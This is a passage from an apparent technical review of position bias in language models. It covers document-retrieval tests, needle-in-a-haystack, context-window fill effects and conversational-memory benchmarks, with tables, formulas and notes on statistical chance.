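In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) applied this method to 2,655 real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. To make the distractors difficult, they used a search system to pick the Wikipedia passages most relevant to each query that did not contain the answer. Each passage had at most 100 tokens, and a prompt with 20 passages averaged about 3,000 tokens. A reply counted as correct if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in it.

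These are the accuracies with 20 documents, in percent:

| Model | No documents | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Answer document only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

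GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell 22 points when the document containing the answer moved from first to tenth place. With the answer in tenth place, the model was less accurate than with no documents, so the distractors lowered accuracy more than the answer document raised it. In a version of the model with a context window four times as large, accuracy changed with position in almost the same way.

Position gaps varied widely among the other models. Claude-1.3 and the open model MPT-30B-Instruct had gaps of only 4 to 5 points. LongChat-13B, also an open model, had a gap of 16 points, nearly all of it due to primacy. Some models therefore already had shallow curves in 2023, which matters for any comparison with newer models.

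The distractors were listed in order of relevance, as search results are, so part of the primacy effect could have come from models having learned that the top results are usually the best. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly when the answer came first and rose slightly when it came in the middle or at the end, but the U-shape remained.

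Model size also affected the shape of the accuracy curve. Among the Llama 2 models, the smallest, with 7 billion parameters, showed almost only recency bias, while those with 13 and 70 billion showed both primacy and recency bias. Fan and colleagues later found the 7-billion-parameter model very insensitive to distant turns, but because bias varies with size, their results may not apply to larger models, even in the same family.

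A second experiment required almost no understanding of language. Each model received a list of up to 300 pairs of long random codes and had to return the partner of a given code. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, but the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo with the larger context window fell to 45.6% at its worst position. When Liu and colleagues put the requested code before the list as well as after it, this model was always correct, wherever the pair appeared.

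The causal mask explains why this can help. If the code appears only at the end, the model processes every pair before it has the code to match, whereas putting the code at the beginning as well lets it identify the right pair on reaching it. For the Wikipedia questions, however, putting the question first as well hardly changed how accuracy varied with position, presumably because recognising an identical code is much easier than judging whether a passage answers a question. A chat assistant normally faces both difficulties, because the homeowner mentions the plaster long before asking about paint and the assistant must judge whether the plaster is relevant.

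### Describing the shape of a curve

The position gap measures how much accuracy varies across positions, but not where it is high or low. Suppose a model's accuracy is 76%, 58%, 54% and 70% at four positions from beginning to end. The gap is 76 − 54 = 22 points, and it would still be 22 if the same four numbers came in any other order.

Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, use two measures that do depend on the order. They gave models several videos at once and scored how much of each video the summary covered, but the formulas work equally well for accuracy. The middle-edge gap for four positions is

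MEG = (C₂ + C₃)/2 − (C₁ + C₄)/2

where Cₚ is the score at position *p*. In the example, this is 56 − 73 = −17, so the middle is 17 points worse than the ends. The other measure is a signed index, which they call directional positional bias:

DPB = Σ αₚCₚ / Σ Cₚ, with αₚ = (2p − P − 1)/(P − 1)

For P = 4 positions, the weights α are −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1. The result is negative if the model does better with earlier positions and positive if it does better with later ones. The example gives (−76 − 19.3 + 18 + 70)/258, or about −0.03.

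| Accuracy by position | Position gap | Middle-edge gap | Signed index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76, 58, 54, 70 | 22 | −17 | −0.03 |
| 76, 70, 58, 54 | 22 | −1 | −0.10 |

The first model has a deep U-shape and the second gets steadily worse towards the end. The signed index alone would suggest that the first model has almost no bias, because strong results at the two ends cancel out. Xu and colleagues found real cases of this, such as InternVL3.5-14B, which had a signed index of 0.07% but a middle-edge gap of −2.65% on one set of videos. It is therefore best to publish accuracy at every position, with these measures as a supplement.

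Their study also shows how to test every item in every position without trying every order. Four videos can be arranged in 24 orders, but the four orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC are enough to put each video in each position once. However, B comes directly after A in three of the four, so if A makes B harder to summarise, this design will not separate that effect well from the effect of position.

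### How large a gap arises by chance

Even a model with no position bias will usually show some position gap, and the size to expect can be calculated. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% at every position. On 500 questions, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205

or about 2 points. If the scores at five positions were independent, the best would exceed the worst by an average of 2.33 standard errors. (This constant comes from the normal distribution and would be larger for more positions.) The average gap would therefore be 4.8 points.

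| Questions | Standard error | Average gap between five independent scores, with no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.5 points | 15.1 points |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 2,655 | 0.9 points | 2.1 points |

Fortunately, the scores in such an experiment usually aren't independent, because the same questions appear at every position. A hard question tends to lower all five scores together. Only questions that a model gets right at one position and wrong at another contribute to the gap between the scores at those positions.

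If a model is equally accurate at two positions, the standard error of the measured difference is √(d/n), where *d* is the share of questions whose result changes between the positions and *n* is the number of questions. At 70% accuracy, if the results at the two positions were independent, *d* would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, and the standard error would be 2.9 points on 500 questions. If only 10% of the questions change, the standard error is 1.4 points. With five positions, the average gap between the best and worst due to chance alone shrinks in the same proportion, from 4.8 points to about 2.3.

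Pairing the questions this way can reveal differences that separate averages would miss. Suppose a model answers 30 of 500 questions correctly only when the evidence is at the beginning, and 12 only when it is in the middle. The difference of 18 questions, or 3.6 percentage points, is only a little more than the unpaired standard error of 2.9 points. But if position made no difference, each of those 42 questions would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur only about 1% of the time.

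To test a whole curve for position bias, a researcher can shuffle each question's five results among the five positions, recalculate the position gap, and repeat this a few thousand times. The share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one estimates the probability of getting such a gap by chance. Alternatively, the researcher can choose a comparison in advance, such as accuracy in the middle against accuracy at the ends. Unlike the position gap, this difference averages zero when there is no bias.

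### Why one hidden sentence became too easy

Greg Kamradt introduced the needle-in-a-haystack test in 2023, and it became a popular way to test longer context windows. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long text and asks the model about it. Repeating this for many depths and lengths gives a grid of results, usually shown as a coloured chart.

*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) describes the simplest needle-in-a-haystack test in RULER, a collection of long-context tests. The text repeats a few sentences such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." One sentence somewhere in it, the needle, gives a "special magic number" for a random pair of words, and the question asks for that number in nearly the same words. The needle is unlike everything around it, and nothing else in the text could be the answer. An attention head that matches similar words can therefore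 score the needle far above the other tokens.

Current models have practically solved this kind of test. According to *HISA* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 found the needle almost perfectly at every depth and length tested. A perfect score shows that a model can retrieve information from every part of its input, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle the bathroom conversation, where the homeowner's final question doesn't mention walls or plaster and the history contains many other remarks that might bear on the choice of paint.

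Models can also find a fact by its content and still fail to identify its position. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the second-to-last letter in a list of four, and it gave the wrong letter 27% of the time. Several models that struggled with such questions could count the items in a list almost perfectly. Writing out reasoning first raised the average accuracy of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on this kind of task from 63% to 94%. In a conversation, the same weakness could affect a request such as "go back to the second-to-last tile you suggested", wherever in the history the tiles appear.

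### Several pieces of evidence

A good answer often depends on more than one earlier remark. The homeowner might have mentioned the plaster in turn 9, a small budget in turn 24 and a dislike of strong smells in turn 50. Tian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, built LongPiBench to test such cases. Each prompt in this benchmark contains about ten relevant pieces of information. In one task, the model has to list every person from China in a long table.

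They varied two things separately. To test absolute position, they kept the ten pieces close together and moved the whole group through 16 places from the beginning to the end. To test spacing, they started with all ten next to each other and spread them out in 16 steps until they covered the whole prompt. The distance between neighbouring pieces at step *l* is

distance = L/(n − 1) × (l − 1)/(N − 1)

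for *n* = 10 pieces, N = 16 steps and a prompt of L tokens. They also chose the starting point of the first piece at random, to limit the influence of absolute position on this test.

The table shows how many of the relevant entries each model found, in percent, with prompts of 32,000 tokens:

| Model | Lowest and highest when the group moves | Pieces adjacent | First step apart | Fully spread out |
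|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99.5–100 | 100 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96–100 | 100 | 84.5 | 80 |
| Claude Haiku | 91.5–99.5 | 100 | 74 | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.5–100 | 100 | 81 | 83 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 80.5–98.5 | 99.5 | 59 | 63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45–99.5 | 95 | 39 | 42.5 |

The group's position hardly affected the commercial models, but all of them found fewer entries when the pieces were apart. Larger Qwen models had much smaller performance gaps between absolute positions. Size helped less with spacing, and even the 72-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to between 63.5% and 87.5%.

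Tian and colleagues attribute the losses to distance, but much of the drop came at the first step, which by their formula puts only about 240 tokens between neighbouring pieces. Claude Haiku lost 26 points at that step and only about 10 more over the next fourteen. Perhaps the exact distance matters less than whether the model can copy a single block or has to carry out ten separate searches.

The results on absolute position may also be too favourable for chat. In the main experiments, the question came both before and after the table. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 14B, performance was much worse when the question came only at the end, where a user's latest message would be. Each task also started from only 15 to 20 hand-labelled examples, so small differences between steps mean little.

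### When the context window fills up

Studies with short prompts often found a U-shaped pattern, with accuracy highest when the evidence was near the beginning or end of the prompt. Some studies with prompts of 100,000 tokens did not find this pattern. *HELMET* (2024), a long-context benchmark, tested evidence at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the evidence was near the end, and in long inputs they often did better with evidence in the middle than at the beginning.

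Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suggest that the conflict comes from measuring length in tokens. They use the share of the context window that the input fills:

L_rel = L_input / L_max

One study tested six open models with context windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, placing the evidence at the beginning, middle or end of the input. It set input length as a share of each model's window, from 6% to 100%, because an input of 8,000 tokens fills the smallest window but only 6% of the largest.

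The U-shape was strongest when the input filled up to half the context window. Beyond that, accuracy fell sharply for evidence at the beginning but held up for evidence at the end. In a full window, accuracy was usually highest for evidence at the end, followed by the middle and then the beginning. The lost-in-the-middle effect disappeared only because accuracy at the beginning had fallen to the level of the middle or below. A test that compared only the beginning and the middle would have shown the bias shrinking and then reversing.

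The bathroom conversation takes up about 1% of a million-token window, which is below the smallest share tested. If the pattern extends that far down and to newer models, being near the beginning should help turn 9, and something from turn 30 would be at greater risk of being missed. Both assumptions are uncertain. A model's developer may also have trained it mostly on inputs much shorter than the advertised window, in which case that window would be the wrong length to compare against.

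Veseli and colleagues also asked whether models failed to find the evidence or failed to reason with it. They paired each reasoning question with a simpler one about a fact needed to answer it. If the text states that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, the simple question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian.

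When a model got the simple question right, it got the reasoning question right 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. When it got the simple question wrong, this fell to between 35% and 52%, roughly what guessing would achieve on these true-or-false questions. When the simple answer was correct, accuracy on the reasoning question also varied much less with position, and for some models the curve was nearly flat. This suggests that position mainly affects finding the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because the model answered the two questions separately and could get either right by guessing. A user could run a similar check on a failed conversation by asking the assistant what the walls are made of. If it answers correctly, the problem is more likely in applying that fact to the choice of paint.

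### The test of 2023 on the models of 2026

Li and colleagues repeated the design of *Lost in the Middle* with eight newer models, up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. They kept the 20 documents and five answer positions and asked 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the position gaps in points, with thinking mode off (thinking mode is a setting in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers):

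| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The English gaps of 2 to 7 points are much smaller than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22-point gap, but most of the curves still had a faint U-shape.

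Li and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks as models grow. The smallest model has the largest gaps, but the trend among the larger models is weak. Averaged over the four languages, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4 both have a gap of 4.1 points, although DeepSeek-V4 has about 200 times as many parameters.

Many of these gaps are also no larger than chance would produce. The same 500 questions appeared at every position, so the paired calculation applies. If accuracy was about 70% and one answer in ten changed between right and wrong from one position to another, an unbiased model would show an average gap of 2.3 points. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points in English would then be no evidence of bias. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, so this can't be settled from the table. The drop in the middle across most models is better evidence of bias than the size of any single gap, since chance alone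 would produce curves of many different shapes.

With thinking mode on, the curves of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 were nearly flat. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. Without thinking, the model had failed to resolve a conflict between documents in 25 of them and had missed the most relevant document in 18. They found no clear reason for the other 22. Because they selected the questions by the total number of correct answers over all five positions, these reasons explain why thinking improved accuracy in general but don't directly explain why it flattened the curve.

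The test is also easier than the one from 2023. Li and colleagues drew the distractors at random from the same dataset, so most were about unrelated subjects, and a few words from the question could be enough to identify the right document. When Liu and colleagues tried random distractors, accuracy rose, but their models still did worse at some positions than others. Easy distractors may well flatten the curve, but they don't guarantee a flat one. The prompts were also short compared with the context windows of current models.

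Finally, Li and colleagues report no closed-book run. If a model can answer 80% of the questions from memory, ignoring the documents in the middle completely could lower its accuracy by at most about 20 points, unless the distractors mislead it. A newer model probably knows more of the answers, so its curve may look flatter for this reason alone. The fall from 22 points to 2 thus reflects better use of the input, an easier test and probably more knowledge.

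### Where newer models still fail

Some tests with more confusing surrounding text have found much larger position effects in recent models. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a primary-school maths problem in the middle or at the end of prompts of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. They filled the rest of each prompt with unrelated encyclopaedia and news text, other maths problems and their solutions, or other problems left unanswered.

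The table shows their results for four models from 2026. The first three columns give accuracy at 8,000 tokens with unanswered problems as filler, and the last gives the change in accuracy from end to middle at 64,000 tokens with solved problems as filler.

| Model | Problem at the end | In the middle | In the middle, with a copy at the end | Change at 64,000 tokens, solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
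| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 68% | 96% | −4 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% | 64% | 96% | +2 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% | 78% | 98% | +2 points |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 44% | 100% | −32 points |

Each percentage comes from only 50 problems, so differences of a few points could be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop from 50 correct answers to 34 is too large to be chance. Thinking mode was on for every model in the table except GLM-5.1, yet this test did not reproduce the nearly flat curves that Li and colleagues found with thinking on.

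The kind of filler made a large difference. An older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, lost 88 points of accuracy in the middle of a 64,000-token prompt when the filler was solved problems, but gained 2 when it was encyclopaedia and news text. The first five models tested often solved one of the filler problems instead of the one they were asked to solve. In the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% at the end.

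This also limits what the test shows about evidence. The text that moves is the task itself, and a model given many unanswered problems may fail to identify which one to solve. Zhang, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions could explain part of the effect. The test is less like the plaster example than like a chat in which a user asks several questions and the assistant leaves one unanswered. Still, it suggests that a model would be more likely to overlook turn 9 after fifty turns about other paints than after fifty turns about football, even with the same length and position.

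The curve can reverse depending on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark tested on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy was highest at the ends when models worked with single words or whole paragraphs. When they had to fit a missing sentence into a document, most did best in the middle. *MGAL* attributes the better middle results to superficial cues such as repeated words and connecting phrases, and cautions against treating them as evidence of good comprehension.

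Task difficulty affects accuracy on long inputs even when the evidence stays in the same position. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. The models did well on several of the basic tasks, but their performance dropped steeply as the tasks became harder. A low score on a long input is therefore evidence of position bias only if the score on the same task improves when the evidence moves.

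None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, and developers' own announcements may not fill such gaps. Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked the main results tables for the four models above and found no scores from needle tests, RULER or similar long-context benchmarks. All four tables featured coding and agent tasks, which don't measure how accuracy changes when the same evidence moves to a different place in the prompt.

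## Measuring recall across the turns and sessions of a long conversation

In a document test, the answer is in a passage written to convey it, and nothing later in the prompt changes it. In a conversation, the answer may be in a passing remark, as when a homeowner mentions lime plaster while asking where to put a towel rail. A later message can replace information given in an earlier one. A good answer may also need facts from several sessions (separate sittings, often days apart).

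The assistant also wrote much of the history itself. If it wrongly assumed in turn 20 that the walls were plasterboard, the history contains two conflicting accounts, and the model has to work out that the homeowner's is correct. Tests of recall in conversation vary widely in how much they cover these difficulties.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Much of this research uses two benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. To build LoCoMo, Maharana and colleagues had pairs of language-model agents chat over many sessions. Each agent had a persona and a timeline of connected life events, and people checked the conversations for consistency (*RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*, 2026). The ten released conversations average 27 sessions of about 22 turns each, and about 16,600 tokens in total (*AMA*, 2026). But *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026)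 describes 50 conversations of about 300 turns, so interpreting a published score requires knowing which version it refers to.

LoCoMo has 1,986 questions of five types, which *RecMem* (2026) describes:

| Type | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | Recall a fact from one session |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Combine facts from several sessions |
| Temporal | 321 | Work out when things happened |
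| Open-domain | 96 | Combine a remembered fact with general knowledge |
| Adversarial | 446 | Notice that the question assumes something false |

Researchers usually drop LoCoMo's adversarial questions and report results on the other 1,540, as in *LycheeMemory V2* (2026). That is about 154 questions per conversation, so one unusual conversation can affect a tenth of the score. The two speakers are also meant to be friends or acquaintances, so LoCoMo doesn't test how an assistant deals with its own earlier advice.

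*LongMemEval* (2024) uses conversations between a user and an assistant to test whether a model can extract a fact, combine sessions, reason about time, use updated information and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. *Hippocampus* (2026) notes that the model answers after the last session. *LongMemEval* follows the needle-in-a-haystack idea and assembles a history of a chosen length around each question. The common version, LongMemEval-S, has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 115,000 tokens. A history of that length fills about 12% of a million-token window, compared with less than 2% for a LoCoMo conversation.

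*A Simple Yet Strong Baseline for Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2025) illustrates typical scoring. A language model judges the answers on both benchmarks, and for LoCoMo there are also two measures of word overlap, BLEU-1 and F1. F1 combines precision P (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall R (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer):

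F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Scores from different measures are not comparable. If the reference is "twice" and the model answers "2 times", F1 is zero because the two share no words. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026), in *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, tested a system on REALTALK, a set of ten conversations that real people wrote over 21 days. Of the system's answers, 6.7% matched the reference exactly, while a model judge accepted 55.9%.

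The next table gives overall accuracy in percent from *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Simple retrieval gives the model only the passages most similar to the question. Mem0 and MERA are memory systems that store facts from earlier sessions and pass a selection to the model. Deng and colleagues developed MERA.

| What the model receives | LoCoMo, Qwen3-30B | LoCoMo, GPT-4o mini | LongMemEval-S, Qwen3-30B | LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o mini |
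|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 74.9 | 71.8 | 54.8 | 56.8 |
| Simple retrieval | 67.0 | 63.6 | 60.8 | 61.0 |
| Mem0 | 43.3 | 61.7 | 39.5 | 53.6 |
| MERA | 77.4 | 67.0 | 71.3 | 65.4 |

Providing the full history worked better than simple retrieval on the shorter benchmark and worse on the longer one. The difference in length could explain this, although the two benchmarks also ask different questions about different kinds of conversation. Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

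An accuracy of 54.8% doesn't show whether the missed facts were in the middle of the history, out of date, or scattered over several sessions. A larger benchmark from August 2026 sorts its questions by where their evidence is.

### A dip in the middle of 400,000 tokens

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates the digital lives of 200 users, with posts, private messages, chatbot conversations and calendar entries. GPT-5.5 generated these from anonymised records of what people liked, watched and skipped on social media over 30 days. A history averages about 400,000 tokens, only part of which is dialogue. The tasks include answering questions, ranking posts and deciding whether to send the user a reminder.

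They tested eight set-ups. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash read the full history in chronological order. Both also worked from a text memory, a short user profile that the model wrote and revised as it read the history in chunks. GPT-5.5 also worked with Mem0. GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, searched the history as a set of files. Overall accuracy ranged from 47.7% to 53.7%.

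Jiang and colleagues then grouped the tasks by the distance, in days and in tokens, between the query and the earliest evidence for the answer. Accuracy was higher when that evidence was very recent or very old than when it was in between. In the text they report this U-shape for every set-up, but in their chart caption they write only that performance "often" drops in the middle.

One possible cause was that the text memories had lost facts from the middle of the month. To test this, they gave GPT-5.5 memories of three sizes:

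| Memory limit | Lines in final memory | Facts that survived | Dip in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 35 | 63.2% | 9% |
| 4,096 tokens | 66 | 83.1% | 7% |
| 8,192 tokens | 102 | 90.8% | 10% |

Larger memories kept many more facts, but the dip remained. Jiang and colleagues conclude that text memories develop their own lost-in-the-middle problem as the model repeatedly rewrites them. At the 4,096-token limit, each update dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines.

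Position bias may not explain all of these results. When GPT-5.5 reads the full history, evidence from the middle of the month is in the middle of its input. In a text memory, that evidence may be elsewhere, because the profile has sections for subjects such as interests and people. Codex and Claude Code get whatever their searches return, in the order they search. If all these set-ups do worse on evidence from the middle of the month, that evidence, or the tasks that depend on it, may differ from the rest.

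### What distance bins mix together

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not perfectly control for position, because early evidence has more chances to be repeated later. Their benchmark's design makes such repetition very common. A long-term preference entered a user's profile only if it had a support score of at least 20, with one point for each explicit action such as a like. Preferences inferred from signals such as watching a video to the end needed a score of at least 50, with half a point for each signal. Short-term interests, such as planning a trip, needed only 3. A preference that first appeared on day 2 may therefore have appeared again on day 29, and the model could rely on the later appearance even though the task is classified as having very old evidence.

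This could produce a U-shape without any position bias. Suppose a model gets 90% of tasks right when the preference is stable and often repeated, and 60% when it is rare or has expired, regardless of position.

| Earliest evidence | Tasks with a stable preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 84% |
| Middle | 30% | 69% |
| Recent | 70% | 81% |

The mix of tasks can have the same effect. With the full history, GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% at not bringing up the same preference in every answer and 12.5% at warning users about a mistake they were about to make. If the first task's share of a bin were 10 percentage points lower and the second's 10 points higher, the bin's accuracy would be 8.4 points lower, which is about the size of the dip. Topic can also matter if, for example, people bring up medical problems at different times from food preferences.

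Statistical adjustment can remove some of these differences, but only those that researchers have thought of and measured. Binned distances also don't always produce a U-shape. For REALTALK's multi-hop questions, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko measured the share of supporting turns that their baseline system retrieved and passed to the model. The share was 32% for turns up to two days old, 41% for three to six days, 32% for seven to thirteen days, and 35% for older turns. Retrieval was therefore best near the middle, though these figures don't show how well the model read the turns it received.

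### Moving sessions while keeping the length fixed

The alternative is to ask the same question several times and change only where the evidence is. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BioMem*, did this with 100 questions about medical conversations from RealMem, a benchmark with many sessions per user. For each question, they divided the history into sessions that contained evidence and unrelated sessions. They then put the unrelated sessions in three different arrangements. With four unrelated sessions (U) and one relevant session (R), these would be:

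| Condition | Order before the question |
|---|---|
| Near | U U U U R |
| Medium | U U R U U |
| Far | R U U U U |

As in the document tests, every version has the same text, length and question, so difficulty, topic and repetition can't explain a difference between versions.

Distance between the evidence and the question had small effects. With A-MEM, a memory system that stores linked notes, scores stayed above 81% when the evidence was up to 26,000 tokens from the question and fell to 76.7% at the greatest distance, around 42,000 tokens. Scores with LightMem, which filters and condenses the history, showed no consistent trend. In a regression on the logarithm of distance, scores declined modestly for both systems.

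Even the drop for A-MEM is uncertain. Li, Xiao and colleagues report the results in five distance bins rather than for the three arrangements. Evidence can't be 42,000 tokens away in a short history, so the furthest bin contains only questions with long histories, which brings back some of the differences that the design had removed. If the 300 answers for each system were spread evenly, each bin would have 60, and a score near 80% would have a standard error of up to 5 points.

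The larger limitation is that both are memory systems. The model that wrote the answer saw only the notes they retrieved, so the experiment tested how distance affects storage and retrieval, not how a model reads a long prompt. It also covered only about a tenth of the length of a PersonaMem-v3 history. The experiment therefore can't rule out that GPT-5.5 overlooks the middle of a 400,000-token prompt, but it casts doubt on the claim that older evidence in a conversation is generally much harder to use.

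*BioMem* also compares the two ways of testing the effect of length. When Li, Xiao and colleagues grouped 325 questions by the natural length of their histories, A-MEM's share of perfect answers fell from about 95% for the shortest histories to between 67% and 74% for the longer ones. When they instead kept the same 100 questions and shortened the histories by removing unrelated early sessions, A-MEM did no worse on the longer versions, scoring 78.3% at a median of 23,000 tokens, 81.7% at 36,000 and 83.0% at 48,000. The two analyses aren't directly comparable because they used different language models and ranges of length, but the results likely differ because long natural histories contain more corrections and more facts to combine.

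Position can also affect models that judge conversations. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) inserted one harmful turn into spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns and asked models for a safety score from 0 to 1. They measured how far each judge's score fell at the level of harm it detected least well. For a Llama model that read transcripts, this drop differed by an average of 0.31 between harm in the first turn and harm in the last. For Qwen2-Audio, the difference was 0.29 with sound and transcript together, but only about 0.03 with the transcript alone. However, GPT-4o wrote a new harmful line for each position, so the wording changed along with the turn.

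### The same fact at eight points in a history

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) also followed individual facts in *MemTrace*, but they let the history grow. They collected 635 facts about 20 simulated users and stopped each history at eight points, from early on to near the end. At each point they asked three types of question about the facts mentioned so far. For the homeowner, these would be what the walls are made of, what the homeowner first thought they were made of, and how that account changed.

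The next table compares average accuracy, in percent, at the first two and last two stopping points. The first three models read the full history, while HippoRAG-v2 retrieves parts of it for GPT-4o mini.

| System | Current state | Earlier state | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.0 → 39.7 | 59.6 → 47.1 | 31.5 → 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 68.8 → 32.7 | 66.2 → 44.2 | 49.0 → 6.7 |
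| GPT-5-nano | 67.8 → 34.8 | 62.4 → 41.9 | 38.4 → 6.5 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 69.7 → 45.4 | 67.6 → 50.9 | 33.0 → 13.4 |

All four did much worse later on, especially when they had to describe a change. At first they did better on the current state of a fact than on an earlier state, but by the end this had reversed. This might be because they held on to old versions of facts, which would look like primacy, or because questions about the current state became harder as updates accumulated.

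These declines are close to what a user would experience over months with an assistant, but they don't isolate the effect of position. As the history gets longer, the facts in it also get older, and there may be more versions of each fact to keep apart. The set of facts tested changes too, since a fact first mentioned late in the history can count only towards the later scores.

*MemTrace* also includes the kind of question that most LoCoMo studies drop. Mem0 declined to answer 99.3% of questions about things the user had never mentioned. But when a question contained a false claim about the user, Mem0 gave the right correction only 14.6% of the time, while the three models that read the full history did so 79% to 89% of the time.

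### Never retrieved, or retrieved but unused

An assistant that retrieves parts of a long history instead of reading all of it can lose a fact at several stages. A search collects candidate turns, a reranker sorts them by relevance, and the system puts the best few into the prompt. The model then reads those turns and writes an answer.

Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko counted the losses at each stage for the 108 multi-hop questions in REALTALK, which have 327 supporting turns between them. Their baseline system had 172 of these turns among its top 60 candidates, but only 114 among the ten turns it gave the model. They then built EviCover, which breaks a question into up to four things to look for and searches for each. It passed on 124. The table shows what happened to the complete set of evidence for each question with EviCover:

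| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| The search never found all of it | 45 |
| The reranker dropped part of it | 3 |
| The choice of the final ten turns dropped part of it | 22 |
| All of it reached the model | 38 |

The search failed so often partly because 63% of the supporting turns that contained text shared no content word with the question. The judge found 89.5% of the answers at least partly correct when all the evidence reached the model, and 71.4% when some was missing. The second figure may be so high because other turns contained the same information or because the judge accepted a refusal to answer. EviCover improved retrieval slightly but did not clearly increase the number of correct answers.

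Long and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that failure to use evidence is a far bigger problem than failure to retrieve it. They checked 300 questions with a simple search tool, which missed the session containing the evidence for 21 of them. It found the session for the other 279, of which the system under test had answered 220 wrongly and 59 correctly. The evidence was therefore available but unused about ten times as often as the tool failed to find it.

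Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defines retrieval. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko required every supporting turn to be in the final prompt. Long and colleagues required only that a separate tool could find the right session, which doesn't show that Mem0 or HippoRAG-v2 found it. The 220 cases may therefore include many retrieval failures. Retrieval can't explain the failures of models that read the full history, because the evidence was in their input. Of the 279 questions for which the tool had found the session, Qwen3.5-35B failed on 232 and Gemini 3 Flash failed on 224.

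Long and colleagues then gave GPT-4o mini the questions each system had failed, with only the relevant evidence. It answered 80% to 84% of them correctly, so most were answerable. Removing the rest of the history also removes its length and the competing facts, so this result doesn't show that position caused the failures.

MERA's results show the same gap between finding supporting turns and using them. By its last round of searching on LongMemEval-S, MERA had found 98.9% of the supporting turns, yet its accuracy was 71.3%. On LoCoMo, repeated searching raised the share of supporting turns it found from 55.5% to 80.5%. These recall figures count turns found at any stage, including any that a later relevance check rejected.

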